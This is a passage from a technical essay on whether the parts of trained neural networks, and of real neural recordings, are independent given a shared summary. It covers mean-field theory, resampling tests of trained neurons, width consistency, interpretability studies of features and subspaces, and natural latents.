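Suppose the modules are pairs of units with an internal coupling of 1, and each unit also has weak couplings, totalling 0.3, to units in thousands of other pairs. Ordinary mean-field theory replaces every other unit, including the partner, with its average. This gives $m = \tanh(1.3\,m)$, which wrongly predicts that the units align, with an average of about $\pm0.75$. In the block version, a small field $\tilde h$ on both units of a pair gives each a mean of about $1.76\,\tilde h$. Since $1.76 \times 0.3 \approx 0.53$ is less than 1, any average alignment dies out and the predicted average is zero,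 which is correct for a very large number of pairs. The two units within a pair still have a correlation of 0.76.

Saul and Jordan applied the method to a hidden Markov model, in which a chain of unobserved states produces the data. They solved the chain exactly and used averages only for weaker long-range effects, such as the influence of an upcoming speech sound on the current one. The method imposes independence between modules, so finding a solution is not evidence that they are independent.

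*Modules or Mean-Fields?* (Parr, Sajid and Friston, 2020) uses the same mathematics to argue that factorisation is a simpler explanation of how the brain works than the common picture, in which specialised modules compute in near isolation and then pass on their results. Under factorisation, the joint distribution is approximately a product, and each factor depends on the others only through their averages. The factors look like modules because we can follow each one separately, but they influence one another all the time.

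This correction is useful because conditional independence doesn't require isolation. But their argument relies on sparse interactions, and sparsity alone doesn't make averages sufficient, as the two-dimensional Ising model showed. The factors have to be large enough to contain the strong interactions, as in Saul and Jordan's method. The simulations are also an easy test because they use quadratic energies, for which the best factorised approximation gets every average exactly right, however strong the interactions.

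### Circuits that share resources

Vaintrob conjectures a similar picture for large trained networks, where the parts are circuits, or groups of weights that together carry out one simple task. A large network would contain many such circuits, each simple enough that the network is effectively infinitely wide by comparison. Except where one circuit builds on another, they would interact mainly by competing for shared resources. The clearest example is the total weight norm, the overall size of the weights, which training usually keeps small.

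A toy calculation shows how this competition could work. Suppose 100 circuits share a total squared norm of 100, and a circuit with squared norm $n$ has an error of $1/n$. The total error is lowest when each has $n = 1$. A little extra squared norm would then reduce a circuit's error at a rate of $1/n^2 = 1$, but it would have to come from other circuits, whose error would rise at the same rate. This rate measures the pressure on each circuit to use less norm. For a single circuit with all the norm, the rate would be only 0.0001. Vaintrob calls the extra pressure emergent regularisation, and expects it to make some circuits behave as they would under mean-field scaling even when the network as a whole uses the standard scaling.

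Removing one of the 100 circuits lowers the price only from 1 to 0.98, so the others barely change. The circuits are therefore nearly independent given the price, which is a single number. This result depends on the limit on total norm. If there were instead a fixed penalty per unit of norm, and the errors added up, the circuits wouldn't interact at all.

The evidence for the conjecture is still indirect. Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem on reduced entropy shows that a simple task has a description that doesn't depend on width, and narrow networks learn modular addition by the same method as infinitely wide ones. Both results concern single tasks. For many tasks at once, Vaintrob pointed to a model of sparse denoising in which the effect of shared resources can be calculated, but had not yet published the complete analysis. Vaintrob also expects exceptions, particularly circuits that rely on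 a few specialised neurons.

A more direct test would be to train one network on two unrelated tasks and another on just the first, giving the single-task network a stronger weight penalty to make up for the missing competition. If the circuits interact only through weight norm, the first task's neurons should have the same distribution of weights in both networks.

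## Can trained neurons be replaced by independent samples?

Theories of wide networks predict that trained neurons behave like independent draws from a common distribution. A resampling test checks this by replacing the trained neurons with fresh draws from that distribution and measuring whether the network still works. The fresh draws represent neurons that training with a different random seed could have produced.

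### How a resampling test works

We fit a probability distribution to the weights of the neurons in one layer, treating each neuron as one data point. We then draw a complete layer of new neurons independently from that distribution, connect them to the layer below, and measure the network's accuracy on examples not used in training or fitting. To test a whole network, we replace the layers one at a time, from the bottom up.

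Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out that small, coordinated changes to many neurons affect a kernel more than large changes to single neurons, so replacing only a few neurons would be too easy a test. Only a complete redraw of a layer removes all the coordination among its neurons.

If a network still works after its trained neurons are replaced by independent samples, it doesn't rely on whatever dependence those neurons had, but they may still have been dependent. In the toy two-layer network from earlier, independent replacements for 1,000 correlated neurons typically miss the target by only about 0.03, and an error that small might not change any of a classifier's answers.

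A failure is harder to interpret. The neurons may depend on one another in a way that matters, the fitted distribution may have the wrong shape, or the layer may be too narrow for sampling errors to average out. Repeating the test on wider networks helps, because sampling error shrinks with width but the error from a badly shaped distribution doesn't.

Success means little if the fitted distribution is very flexible. In the extreme case, we could draw with replacement from the list of trained neurons. Each trained neuron would have about a 37% chance of being absent from the new layer. A network that relied on ten specialised neurons would keep all ten only about 1% of the time, so the test could still detect that reliance. But success would show only that most neurons have substitutes, and the global summary would be the entire layer. A mixture of many bell curves has the same problem, since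 Beiran and colleagues proved that enough populations can approximate almost any collective behaviour. So we should always compare the number of parameters in the fitted distribution with the number of weights it replaces.

We also need controls. A network with random hidden layers and a trained output layer shows how much accuracy the architecture provides without learned features. In another control, we draw neurons whose weights have the right overall variance but are uncorrelated, to test whether the details of the fit matter. If we retrain the output layer after resampling, we must also retrain it in the controls, because a new output layer can compensate for poor neurons below it.

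### Aligning each layer with the one below

In a deep network, each of a neuron's weights applies to a particular neuron in the layer below. Suppose neuron 1 in that layer responds to fur and neuron 2 to sky, but resampling the layer swaps them. A new neuron in the layer above that should respond to fur would then respond to sky. In real samples the mismatch is greater, because the signal for fur may be spread over hundreds of neurons in a different pattern each time.

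Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, solve this problem with a rotation. If two layers have the same kernel, we can turn one layer's activations into the other's by rotating them, possibly with a reflection. Let $\phi(x)$ be the trained layer's activations on input $x$, and let $\hat\phi(x)$ be the resampled layer's. We look for the rotation $A$ that minimises

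$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert A\hat\phi(x) - \phi(x)\rVert^2.$$

This has an exact solution. We compute the table of average products $\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x)\hat\phi(x)^{\mathsf T}]$, write its singular value decomposition as $USV^{\mathsf T}$, and set $A = UV^{\mathsf T}$. We then draw weights $w'$ from the distribution fitted to the next layer and give the new neuron the weights $w = A^{\mathsf T}w'$. Its input is

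$$w\cdot\hat\phi(x) = w'\cdot A\hat\phi(x) \approx w'\cdot\phi(x),$$

which is nearly what a neuron with weights $w'$ would receive in the trained network.

The rainbow model assumes that the neurons in each layer are independent given the layers below, and that the lower layers affect their distribution only through this rotation. Guth and colleagues prove that all sufficiently wide rainbow networks built from the same distributions compute nearly the same function. The proof assumes independence, so only experiments can show whether trained networks fit the model. Their experiments use the simplest version, in which each layer's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, so the covariance matrix of the weights specifies the whole distribution.

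### Resampling an image classifier

The main test used scattering networks. Each layer applies fixed filters called wavelets, which pick out patterns of particular sizes and orientations, and training determines only how to combine the results. A network with seven hidden layers reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

Guth and colleagues estimated the covariances from a single trained network and redrew all seven layers. At the largest width they tried, resampling lowered accuracy from 92% to 85%, and retraining the output layer raised it to 89%. Wider networks matched their resampled versions more closely, as we would expect if sampling error caused part of the drop in accuracy.

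Most methods that use fixed kernels with no learned features get less than 83% on this dataset. But Guth and colleagues also cite one that gets 90%, slightly more than their resampled network with a new output layer. These methods use different architectures, so the comparison is loose. A better control would be the same scattering network with unlearned covariances and a retrained output layer. Without it, we can't tell from the accuracy figures how much of the resampled network's performance comes from what the original network had learned.

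The weights themselves are more informative. Guth and colleagues trained 50 networks and found that one set of covariances, suitably rotated, described the weights of all 50. This supports the claim that the summary is the same in every run. When they removed the effect of the covariances, the remaining weights looked much more like independent random numbers. Only 2%, 4% and 8% of the eigenvalues in the second, fourth and sixth layers fell outside the range that independent entries would produce. For the original weights, the figure could exceed 25% in the sixth layer. However, they note that the trained weights can still be statistically distinguished from draws from a normal distribution.

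The way these networks trained suggests a reason for the independence. Training stretched the cloud of neurons along a few directions, and the neurons barely moved relative to one another. In symbols, the weights of a layer at time $t$ were approximately

$$W(t) \approx W(0)\,C(t)^{1/2},$$

where $W(0)$ holds the random starting weights and $C(t)$ is the covariance that the layer has learned by then. Every neuron undergoes the same stretch from its own independent starting point, so the trained neurons are nearly independent given the stretch. Unlike in the lazy regime, the stretch can be large.

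A covariance matrix is a shorter description of a layer than its weights, but not always much shorter. For a layer of 128 neurons with 128 inputs each, the matrix has 8,256 distinct entries, about half the number of weights (16,384). In a smaller scattering network with layers of this width, Guth and colleagues could restrict the weights to about 30 directions without losing accuracy. A covariance matrix limited to 30 directions needs about 3,400 numbers, roughly a fifth of the number of weights.

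The same method failed on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at the widths people use. Guth and colleagues conclude that the bell-curve model is too restrictive to describe all trained networks. They also expect it to fail for ordinary convolutional networks, which learn their own filters. Those filters respond to particular orientations and frequencies, and no single bell curve centred on zero can produce that variety.

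This failure doesn't show that the neurons depend on one another, because independent neurons can follow a distribution with several clusters. A separate problem arose with ResNet-18, a common convolutional design, trained on ImageNet. In most layers, the activations of different networks approached a common limit as the networks got wider. But in the last few layers, the error after alignment was about as large as the activations, so the model had no common kernel to use at those widths.

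### Recurrent networks that need more than one population

Guth and colleagues suggest using a mixture of bell curves. Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2020) had already tried this in *Complementary roles of dimensionality and population structure in neural computations*, with recurrent networks trained on neuroscience tasks. These networks have low-rank couplings like those in the earlier population model, so a short list of numbers describes each neuron. The numbers refer to the collective variables rather than to individual neurons, so no alignment is needed.

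In a rank-one network for one of the tasks, each neuron has seven such numbers, so a network of 512 neurons has 3,584. A single seven-dimensional Gaussian has only 35 parameters, made up of seven means and 28 variances and covariances. Having so few parameters makes this a far more demanding test than fitting a full covariance matrix to a wide layer.

One population was enough for three tasks: judging the sign of a noisy signal, comparing two stimuli separated by a delay, and combining two signals into one decision. It failed on two tasks in which the correct response to a stimulus depends on another input. In context-dependent decision-making, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue that specifies which one to judge. In delayed match-to-sample, it reports whether a second stimulus matches the first. Networks resampled from two populations could do both.

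The context task needs two populations because the neurons of a single population centred on zero share one average slope, so a cue that suppresses one signal also suppresses the other. With two populations, the cue can push one into the flat part of its activation function, where it passes on little of its signal, and leave the other responsive. Networks of higher rank, which have more collective variables, still performed the task poorly after resampling if they had only one population, even when the researchers adjusted the fitted distribution to improve performance.

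So the failure with one population comes from the shape of the distribution, since the neurons in the successful two-population networks are also drawn independently, each with a randomly assigned population. For the context task this summary has only 71 numbers, so the success is good evidence that the network can work without further coordination between neurons. The evidence is weaker for delayed match-to-sample, because the researchers had to train the fitted distributions further before the resampled networks worked.

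The number of populations can also vary between networks that solve the same task. With different training settings, one network solved the context task using three populations, plus a fourth group of neurons that took no part in it. A summary fitted to one network may therefore be wrong for another.

The test can also fail in networks with unrestricted couplings. Training adds a learned part to the random starting couplings, and the two parts become correlated. Resampling only the learned part destroys this correlation, so performance can drop even when the populations don't matter. Networks that started with weaker random couplings lost less performance. A similar problem occurs in layered networks when a resampled layer isn't aligned with the one below.

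A newer theory suggests that tests with a single bell curve should fail more often as networks learn more. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* (Clark, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) uses a parameter to control how much training restructures the couplings. In the limit of many neurons, the neurons are independent samples at every setting of this parameter. Their input currents follow a bell curve when the couplings are random, but learning favours neurons whose activity is useful for the task, which changes the distribution's shape. A bell curve fitted to these neurons would give the wrong answer even though they are independent. The experiment with 2,048 separately trained neurons avoided this problem by letting training produce the distribution.

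### Do wider networks settle on one distribution?

If neurons are draws from a distribution that doesn't depend on width, networks of different widths should have the same kernels, the same histograms of neuron activity and nearly the same outputs. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) tests this with the μP scaling, mainly in training that repeats little or no data.

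The width at which networks began to agree depended on the task. On the small images of CIFAR-5M, 128 channels per layer were enough for a complete pass through the data. On ImageNet, about 512 channels were enough for four passes. Transformers trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass. Sufficiently wide networks gave similar outputs on individual test examples, as well as similar average performance.

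On CIFAR-5M, training changed the histogram of pre-activations from a bell curve to another shape that was nearly the same at every width. This is evidence that trained neurons have a common distribution, but not that they are independent, because the histogram could look the same even if the neurons were coordinated. In the transformers, the attention patterns also converged as width increased. But Vyas and colleagues increased the width by enlarging each head while keeping the number of heads fixed, so this result is little help in judging whether many heads become independent.

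The agreement broke down later in training on the harder tasks, starting with the narrowest networks. Part of the difference was random variation between training runs. This variation shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, and averaging the outputs of several networks reduces it. But an average of several narrow networks still performed worse than a single wide one.

In a two-layer network with mean-field scaling, averaging the outputs of ten networks with 100 neurons each is the same as building one network from all 1,000 neurons. If narrow networks were small samples from the wide network's distribution, the average would perform about as well as a wide network. A systematic gap between the two means that the distribution changes with width, so a distribution fitted to a narrow network is the wrong one to resample from when building a wide network.

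The gap also didn't shrink in proportion to $1/N$, the rate that an expansion around the infinite-width limit predicts, to lowest order, for networks of width $N$. After long training on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the loss closely fitted $CN^{-\beta} + D$, but $\beta$ depended on the task and was clearly different from 1. When the networks saw the same images many times, their training losses didn't converge at any width that Vyas and colleagues tried.

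### Fluctuations at finite width

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculate how much the summary varies between runs. In the kernel theory of deep networks, where a set of kernels and outputs $q$ has weight $e^{NS(q)}$, the curvature of $S$ at its stationary point $q_\infty$ determines the size of the fluctuations:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(q) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\big[\nabla^2 S(q_\infty)\big]^{-1}.$$

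Kernels therefore vary by about $1/\sqrt N$ from run to run. As in Hanin's random networks, this variation makes the neurons in a layer slightly dependent across seeds unless we condition on each run's kernels.

They checked the scaling on two-layer networks trained on a single example, including 1,000 networks of width 256. The squared deviations from the infinite-width theory fell in proportion to $1/N$. Networks that learned features more strongly varied less in their final predictions on a new input, so in this case learning brought the neurons closer to having a fixed shared summary.

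More data has the opposite effect. In a two-layer linear network trained on $P$ unstructured examples, each example contributes its own fluctuation, and the total variance is of order $P/N$. With 1,000 neurons, this is about 1% for ten examples, but the approximation breaks down for 1,000 examples. A width of 128 was enough for the five million images in CIFAR-5M, although it is far smaller than this estimate would require. The likely reason is that photographs share a lot of structure, so their fluctuations are far from separate.

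They also trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Narrower networks learned more slowly, even after averaging over eight runs. The change in learning speed was proportional to $1/N$ for wide networks, but below about 100 channels this correction was not enough.

Neurons can sometimes stay independent even when the amount of data grows with the width. In *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) let the width, the number of examples and the input dimension grow together. For each neuron, they follow a signal averaged over the training set, and these signals become independent across neurons. The summary then needs tables indexed only by training time. For 100 recorded times, such a table has 5,050 distinct entries, compared with about 5 billion if it also covered 1,000 inputs. This simplification requires a linear network,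 because a nonlinearity would prevent us from swapping the sum over examples with the sum over neurons.

### Language models

None of these resampling experiments used a language model. The closest evidence is the consistency of transformers across widths, which concerns averages and histograms.

A test on a transformer could begin with one fully connected block. Each of its neurons reads from the residual stream through one list of weights and writes back through another, so we would fit a distribution to both lists together. Leaving the rest of the model unchanged would preserve the residual stream's coordinates, so we wouldn't need an alignment step. For a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and a block of 16,384 neurons, a bell curve would have about 34 million parameters, a quarter of the 134 million weights it replaced. Given the failure on ImageNet, a single bell curve would probably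 fit poorly, so the experiment should gradually increase the number of populations and record how many it takes for the model's predictions to recover.

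## Are the parts of one trained network independent across inputs?

Interpretability researchers usually study one trained network on many inputs, but the theorems about wide networks mostly concern a fixed input and a network that varies from seed to seed. Resampling tests also address this second case.

### Why the mean-field theorems don't settle it

Suppose each input is a list of independent numbers with variance 1. Across inputs, the correlation between the pre-activations of two neurons is then the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

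$$\mathrm{Corr}(z_1,z_2) = \frac{w_1\cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert}.$$

If the weight vectors are drawn independently from a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the correlation between two neurons across inputs typically has a magnitude of about 0.03. If training stretches the distribution until each vector lies almost entirely along one shared direction, the correlation is close to $+1$ or $-1$. In both cases, the neurons are independent across seeds. So a network that learns a few features strongly can have neurons that are highly correlated across inputs, even if mean-field theory describes it perfectly.

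We also need a different summary, one that varies with the input, such as the layer's activity along a few directions. A trained network's kernels describe a fixed list of inputs and don't change when we show the network a new photograph, so conditioning on them can't remove any correlation across photographs.

We can still use the kernel to find directions to try. Let $A$ be a table of a layer's activations, with a row for each of $N$ neurons and a column for each of $P$ inputs. The kernel is $A^{\mathsf T}A/N$, and the table of average products between neurons is $AA^{\mathsf T}/P$. These two tables have the same non-zero eigenvalues, up to a constant factor. If ten eigenvalues make up most of the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues, ten directions contain most of the layer's activity. But the neurons may still depend on one another even when we know the activity along those directions.

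### How to run the test

1. Choose the parts, for example the 2,000 neurons of one layer, and set aside half of them for computing the summary. Testing the other half avoids the slight negative correlation that arises when we condition on an average that includes the tested neurons.
2. On one set of inputs, fit a summary of $d$ numbers. A simple choice is the activity of the first 1,000 neurons along their top $d$ principal components, the perpendicular directions in which their activity varies most. Then fit a prediction of each test neuron from the summary.
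3. On fresh inputs, subtract these predictions and measure how much the remainders depend on one another.
4. Increase $d$ until the dependence stops falling.
5. Repeat everything on controls.

One control is a random network of the same design, which shows how much of the result comes from the architecture and the inputs. Another is to group inputs with nearly the same summary and shuffle each neuron's values separately within each group. This removes dependence between neurons at a fixed summary but keeps each neuron's relation to the summary, so it shows how much dependence we would measure by chance.

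For example, suppose the neurons obey

$$x_i = 0.6\,s + 0.5\,c_i\,t + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $s$ and $t$ are independent properties of the input with variance 1, such as brightness and contrast. Half the neurons have $c_i = +1$ and half have $c_i = -1$. The noise has variance 0.39 and represents other details of the input, different for each neuron. With 1,000 test neurons and 10,000 fresh inputs, the test would give approximately these results:

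| Summary | Typical size of a remaining correlation | 1,000 × mean squared correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 192 |
| $s$ | 0.39 | 153 |
| $s$ and $t$ | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The last row is what chance alone produces with 10,000 inputs, so a summary of two numbers is enough. With only $s$ in the summary, half of the pairs have a correlation of $+0.39$ and the other half $-0.39$. These average to zero, so a researcher who checked only the average would wrongly conclude that $s$ is enough.

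The earlier layer of 1,000 neurons with random weights has no short summary, so the last column would stay near 1 even after we conditioned on its ten strongest directions. The value of $d$ also has to be small compared with the number of neurons we would have to pin to get the same result, because the pinning lemma guarantees that pinning enough neurons gives this result in any network.

### Three ways to get the wrong answer

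The summary may identify the input, in which case any network passes the test trivially, even a random one. Suppose the inputs are photographs of one object, each taken from a different angle. The sine and cosine of the angle then specify the photograph. We should therefore report how much of each neuron's variance remains when the summary is fixed. In the worked example, 39% remains.

Correlation can also miss dependence. Suppose a network represents the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle. Over a week, the horizontal and vertical coordinates have zero correlation. But the horizontal coordinate narrows the day down to at most two possibilities, and so provides 1.95 of the 2.81 bits needed to specify the vertical one. To detect this dependence, we need an estimate of mutual information, or a flexible model trained to predict one part from the summary and the other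 parts. The problem is worse if the parts are principal components of a layer's activity. These are uncorrelated by construction in every network, so their lack of correlation is not evidence that they are independent.

Whether the parts are independent also depends on which inputs we use. Suppose the neurons in a group are independent, each with variance 1, within ordinary prose and within computer code, but every neuron's mean is higher by 1 on code. On an equal mixture of the two, each pair has a correlation of 0.2. Conditioning on a one-bit summary that records whether the input is prose or code removes this correlation. A researcher who tested only prose would conclude that the neurons are independent without any summary. It makes sense to run the test on several kinds of input and to check whether a summary fitted to one still works on another.

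### Connections, damage and degeneracy

None of the following studies of artificial networks conditioned on a short global summary. In the earliest, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues looked for modules in the weights. They treated each network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as link strengths. They divided each graph into 12 clusters and measured the share of each cluster's total link strength that led outside it. This share averaged about 86% in their untrained fully connected networks.

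Training usually lowered the share, but any uneven distribution of weights can also lower it, so Filan and colleagues also compared the networks with versions whose weights were shuffled within each layer. Each of six large image classifiers was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions, but many smaller networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. In one experiment, networks saw two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum, so that separate neurons could process each digit. Relative to their shuffled versions, these networks were more clusterable than networks trained on pairs of matching digits.

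This measure doesn't use the data, so we can't use it to determine whether the clusters are independent across inputs. Two clusters with no links between them will be correlated if they receive input from related parts of the same photograph.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2021) tested whether such clusters do distinct jobs. They removed one cluster's neurons from one layer at a time and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. Unusually many clusters mattered more than the random groups. But the typical cluster often didn't, and in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet it mattered slightly less than a random group. The clusters also showed little sign of specialising in particular image categories.

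Some of the clusters grouped neurons by correlations between their activations instead of by their weights. A single artificial image could often excite such a cluster more strongly than a random group of neurons, as we would expect when the neurons in a cluster were chosen because their activity rises and falls together. This result doesn't show whether different clusters are independent.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect modules in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A network is degenerate if we can change its weights in some direction without changing what it computes. These freedoms can interfere with one another. For example, if the loss is $w_1^2w_2^2$ and both weights are zero, changing either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. Freedoms in modules that don't interact can't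 interfere, so the network has at least as much freedom as its modules have in total. According to singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of degeneracies, training favours solutions with more freedom, so it may favour modular ones.

This suggests searching for modules by dividing the network to minimize the sum of the logarithms of the connection strengths between modules. Each strength is first divided by the square root of the loss we are willing to ignore. If that loss is 0.0001, connections below 0.01 add nothing to the sum, and two connections of strength 0.1 add as much as one of strength 1. The argument is heuristic, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the best solutions to real problems may not be modular. The argument also concerns changes to the weights, not variation in the inputs. But if one module influences another through only a few activations, those activations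 would be a natural summary to try in the test.

### Features and subspaces

Later studies measured dependence across inputs directly, using parts that training had not defined in advance. Many rely on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked when a representation with several dimensions is a single part. They rotated a two-dimensional cloud of activations and estimated the mutual information between its two coordinates at each angle. The smallest value is the separability index, and if it is near zero, the cloud splits into two independent parts. A second index measures what fraction of the points a single projection can place close to zero, which detects pairs of features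 that are never active together. The researchers grouped GPT-2 autoencoder features into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters using both indices. Circular representations of weekdays, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

The models also use these circles. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In early layers, moving the activation to another day's place on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations.

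The separability index conditions only on the feature being active, which may exaggerate how inseparable some features are. Suppose two coordinates are $ru$ and $rv$, where $u$ and $v$ are independent, normally distributed variables with equal variance and $r$ is a varying intensity that they share. The coordinates are dependent however we rotate them, but they are independent once we know $r$. Engels and colleagues found that the strongest direction in their circular clusters was an intensity, which determined the radius of the circle. Conditioning on intensity wouldn't separate the weekdays, because the coordinates of points on a circle are dependent even when the radius is fixed. It might separate other clusters.

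A cruder way to handle a dominant direction is to delete it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) leaves out the first principal component when it scores autoencoders trained on Pythia-1.4B, a small language model. If that component also sets the scale of the others, deleting it leaves them dependent.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, searched for parts that are as independent as possible. They rotated the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 Small and cut it into subspaces of 32 dimensions. They then adjusted the rotation to bring activations closer to their nearest neighbours within each subspace. Short distances indicate low entropy. A rotation can't change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the entropies of the subspaces lowers their total correlation. The method merged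 any two subspaces that still shared too much mutual information.

In the best version, four layers each ended up with 11 to 13 subspaces. Different subspaces held, among other things, the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Huang and Hahn tested them by replacing the contents of one subspace at a time with its contents on a different input. In a task where the model has to name a year later than a given one, replacing the contents of one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by about 30 percentage points. Replacing those of any other subspace lowered it by at most 5.4 points. Huang and Hahn scored how concentrated the effects were, from 0 for an effect spread evenly over the subspaces to nearly 1 for an effect in only one. The average over their tests was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from autoencoder features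 and 0.21 for a random rotation.

These parts are useful, but they may be far from independent. The method merged two subspaces only if their mutual information exceeded 0.04 nats per dimension. Two 64-dimensional subspaces could therefore share about 5 nats without being merged, enough to pick out one of roughly 170 equally likely possibilities. The number of subspaces per layer also varied from 5 to 19 depending on the settings. When Huang and Hahn fitted the rotation to a different collection of web text, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.61.

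Some of the remaining dependence must come from language itself. The topic of a text helps predict its next word, so we shouldn't expect the topic subspace and the current-token subspace to be independent. A natural next step is to treat the topic subspace as the global summary and test whether the other subspaces are independent given its contents.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that single autoencoder features are often poor candidates for independent parts. A quantity such as temperature can lie along a curve in a language model's activations. An autoencoder may cover the curve with many features, each active over a short stretch. Features for different stretches are then rarely active together, which makes them dependent.

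To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues recorded which features were active on each input and fitted a model like the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick magnet, with a coupling for each pair of features. A coupling describes how two features depend on each other when all the others are held fixed. In artificial data with known curves and 512 features, the strong couplings formed blocks that matched the curves. This analysis conditions each pair on the state of the other 510 features rather than on a shared global summary. The strong interactions are local, as in the two-dimensional Ising model, so treating each block as a single part may work better than treating each feature separately.

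### Pieces of the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, wrote each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters as a sum of rank-one pieces. They optimised for pieces where only a few are needed on any one input and the rest can be partly or wholly removed, in any combination, without changing the output much. They used an adversarial search to find the combinations that changed the output most. In the attention layers, the pieces usually spanned several heads, which suggests that a single head is often the wrong part to study.

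This is a demanding test of independence under intervention, because the pieces a given input doesn't need must be removable together as well as one by one. It doesn't test statistical independence. If several pieces handle French, the model will need all of them on French text and none of them on most other text, so whether it needs one predicts whether it needs the others. Language would be an obvious shared summary, and a record of which pieces each input needs would be good data for testing whether the pieces are statistically independent given the language.

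### One latent field in a brain recording

A study of real neurons comes closest to the full test. Di Carlo, Mignacco and colleagues (2025), in *Extended mean–field theories for networks of real neurons*, analysed several recordings, including one of 1,416 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus. They counted each neuron as active ($s_n = +1$) or silent ($s_n = -1$) in each short time interval, which corresponds to one input in our test. They then fitted maximum entropy models. Such a model is the most random distribution that reproduces chosen measurements, so it contains no more dependence than those measurements require.

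The simplest summary is the total activity of the population. Matching its mean and variance gives the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, with a constant field on every unit. The usual large-network approximation sets a maximum variance for any given mean, and the variance in the recordings consistently exceeded that maximum. An exact calculation could match both, but it predicted two separate peaks in the distribution of total activity, which the data don't have.

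A better model matches each neuron's mean activity and the whole distribution of activity $\varphi = \sum_n W_n s_n$ along one direction:

$$P(s) \propto \exp\!\Big(\sum_n h_n s_n - N\,U(\varphi)\Big).$$

The numbers $h_n$ set the neurons' means, and the data determine the function $U$. Di Carlo and colleagues describe this as a single latent field that acts on all the neurons, which respond to it independently. They used the direction in which the neurons' activity was most strongly correlated. A simulation of the model reproduced both kinds of measurement well.

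One field was still far from enough. If the neurons were independent, their joint entropy would be about 0.13 bits per neuron, or 184 bits in total. The field lowered this by about 5%, or 9 bits, which equals the total correlation in this model. The real neurons must have at least that much total correlation, because the model has the least dependence compatible with the measurements. About 200 directions, fitted one at a time, each lowered the entropy by more than the 0.13 bits of a single neuron. We don't know how many of them a joint model would need, but a summary of 200 numbers would be a seventh the size of the population.

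The study also had good controls. Random directions lowered the entropy only slightly. Shuffling some of the time intervals separately for each neuron kept each neuron's mean but weakened the correlations between neurons. The shuffling also moved the fitted model away from a critical point, where collective fluctuations become very large, so the means alone don't explain why the real network appears to be near a critical point.

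But the simulation checked only quantities that Di Carlo and colleagues had used to fit the model. To complete the test, we would take new intervals with nearly the same $\varphi$ and measure whether the neurons still predict one another. They almost certainly would, because so many other directions are informative.

We could apply the same method to a trained network, since a ReLU neuron is also either on or off. Brain recordings are short compared with the number of pairs of neurons, which makes it hard to fit many fields at once. But we can run a trained network on millions of inputs, so we could keep adding fields until the remaining dependence fell to the level expected by chance.

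## Is the shared summary a natural abstraction?

Two researchers could agree on every prediction about a network's neurons and still use quite different summaries to explain them. If nobody could translate one summary into the other, the choice of summary would depend on the researcher as much as on the network. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when a translation must exist. They hope to explain why different minds often arrive at the same concepts, or "natural abstractions". A latent is a variable in an observer's model that the observer doesn't measure directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets two conditions.

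### Mediation and redundancy

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of a system and $\Lambda$ a latent. The mediation condition is that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, which is the conditional independence we have been discussing. The redundancy condition is that we can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone. Temperature meets both conditions, almost exactly, in a gas that has settled down. Two well-separated chunks of the gas are independent given the temperature, and a measurement of either chunk reveals it. (With many parts, a weaker version of redundancy requires only that we can recover the latent after leaving out any one part.)

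Real systems meet the conditions only approximately, so each condition has an error:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{med}} = I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{red}} = \max_i H(\Lambda\mid X_i)$$

The mediation error is the dependence that remains among the parts once we know the latent. For more than two parts, it is the total correlation given the latent. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after we see one part.

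The main theorem concerns two latents. If $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$, with an error of at most

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

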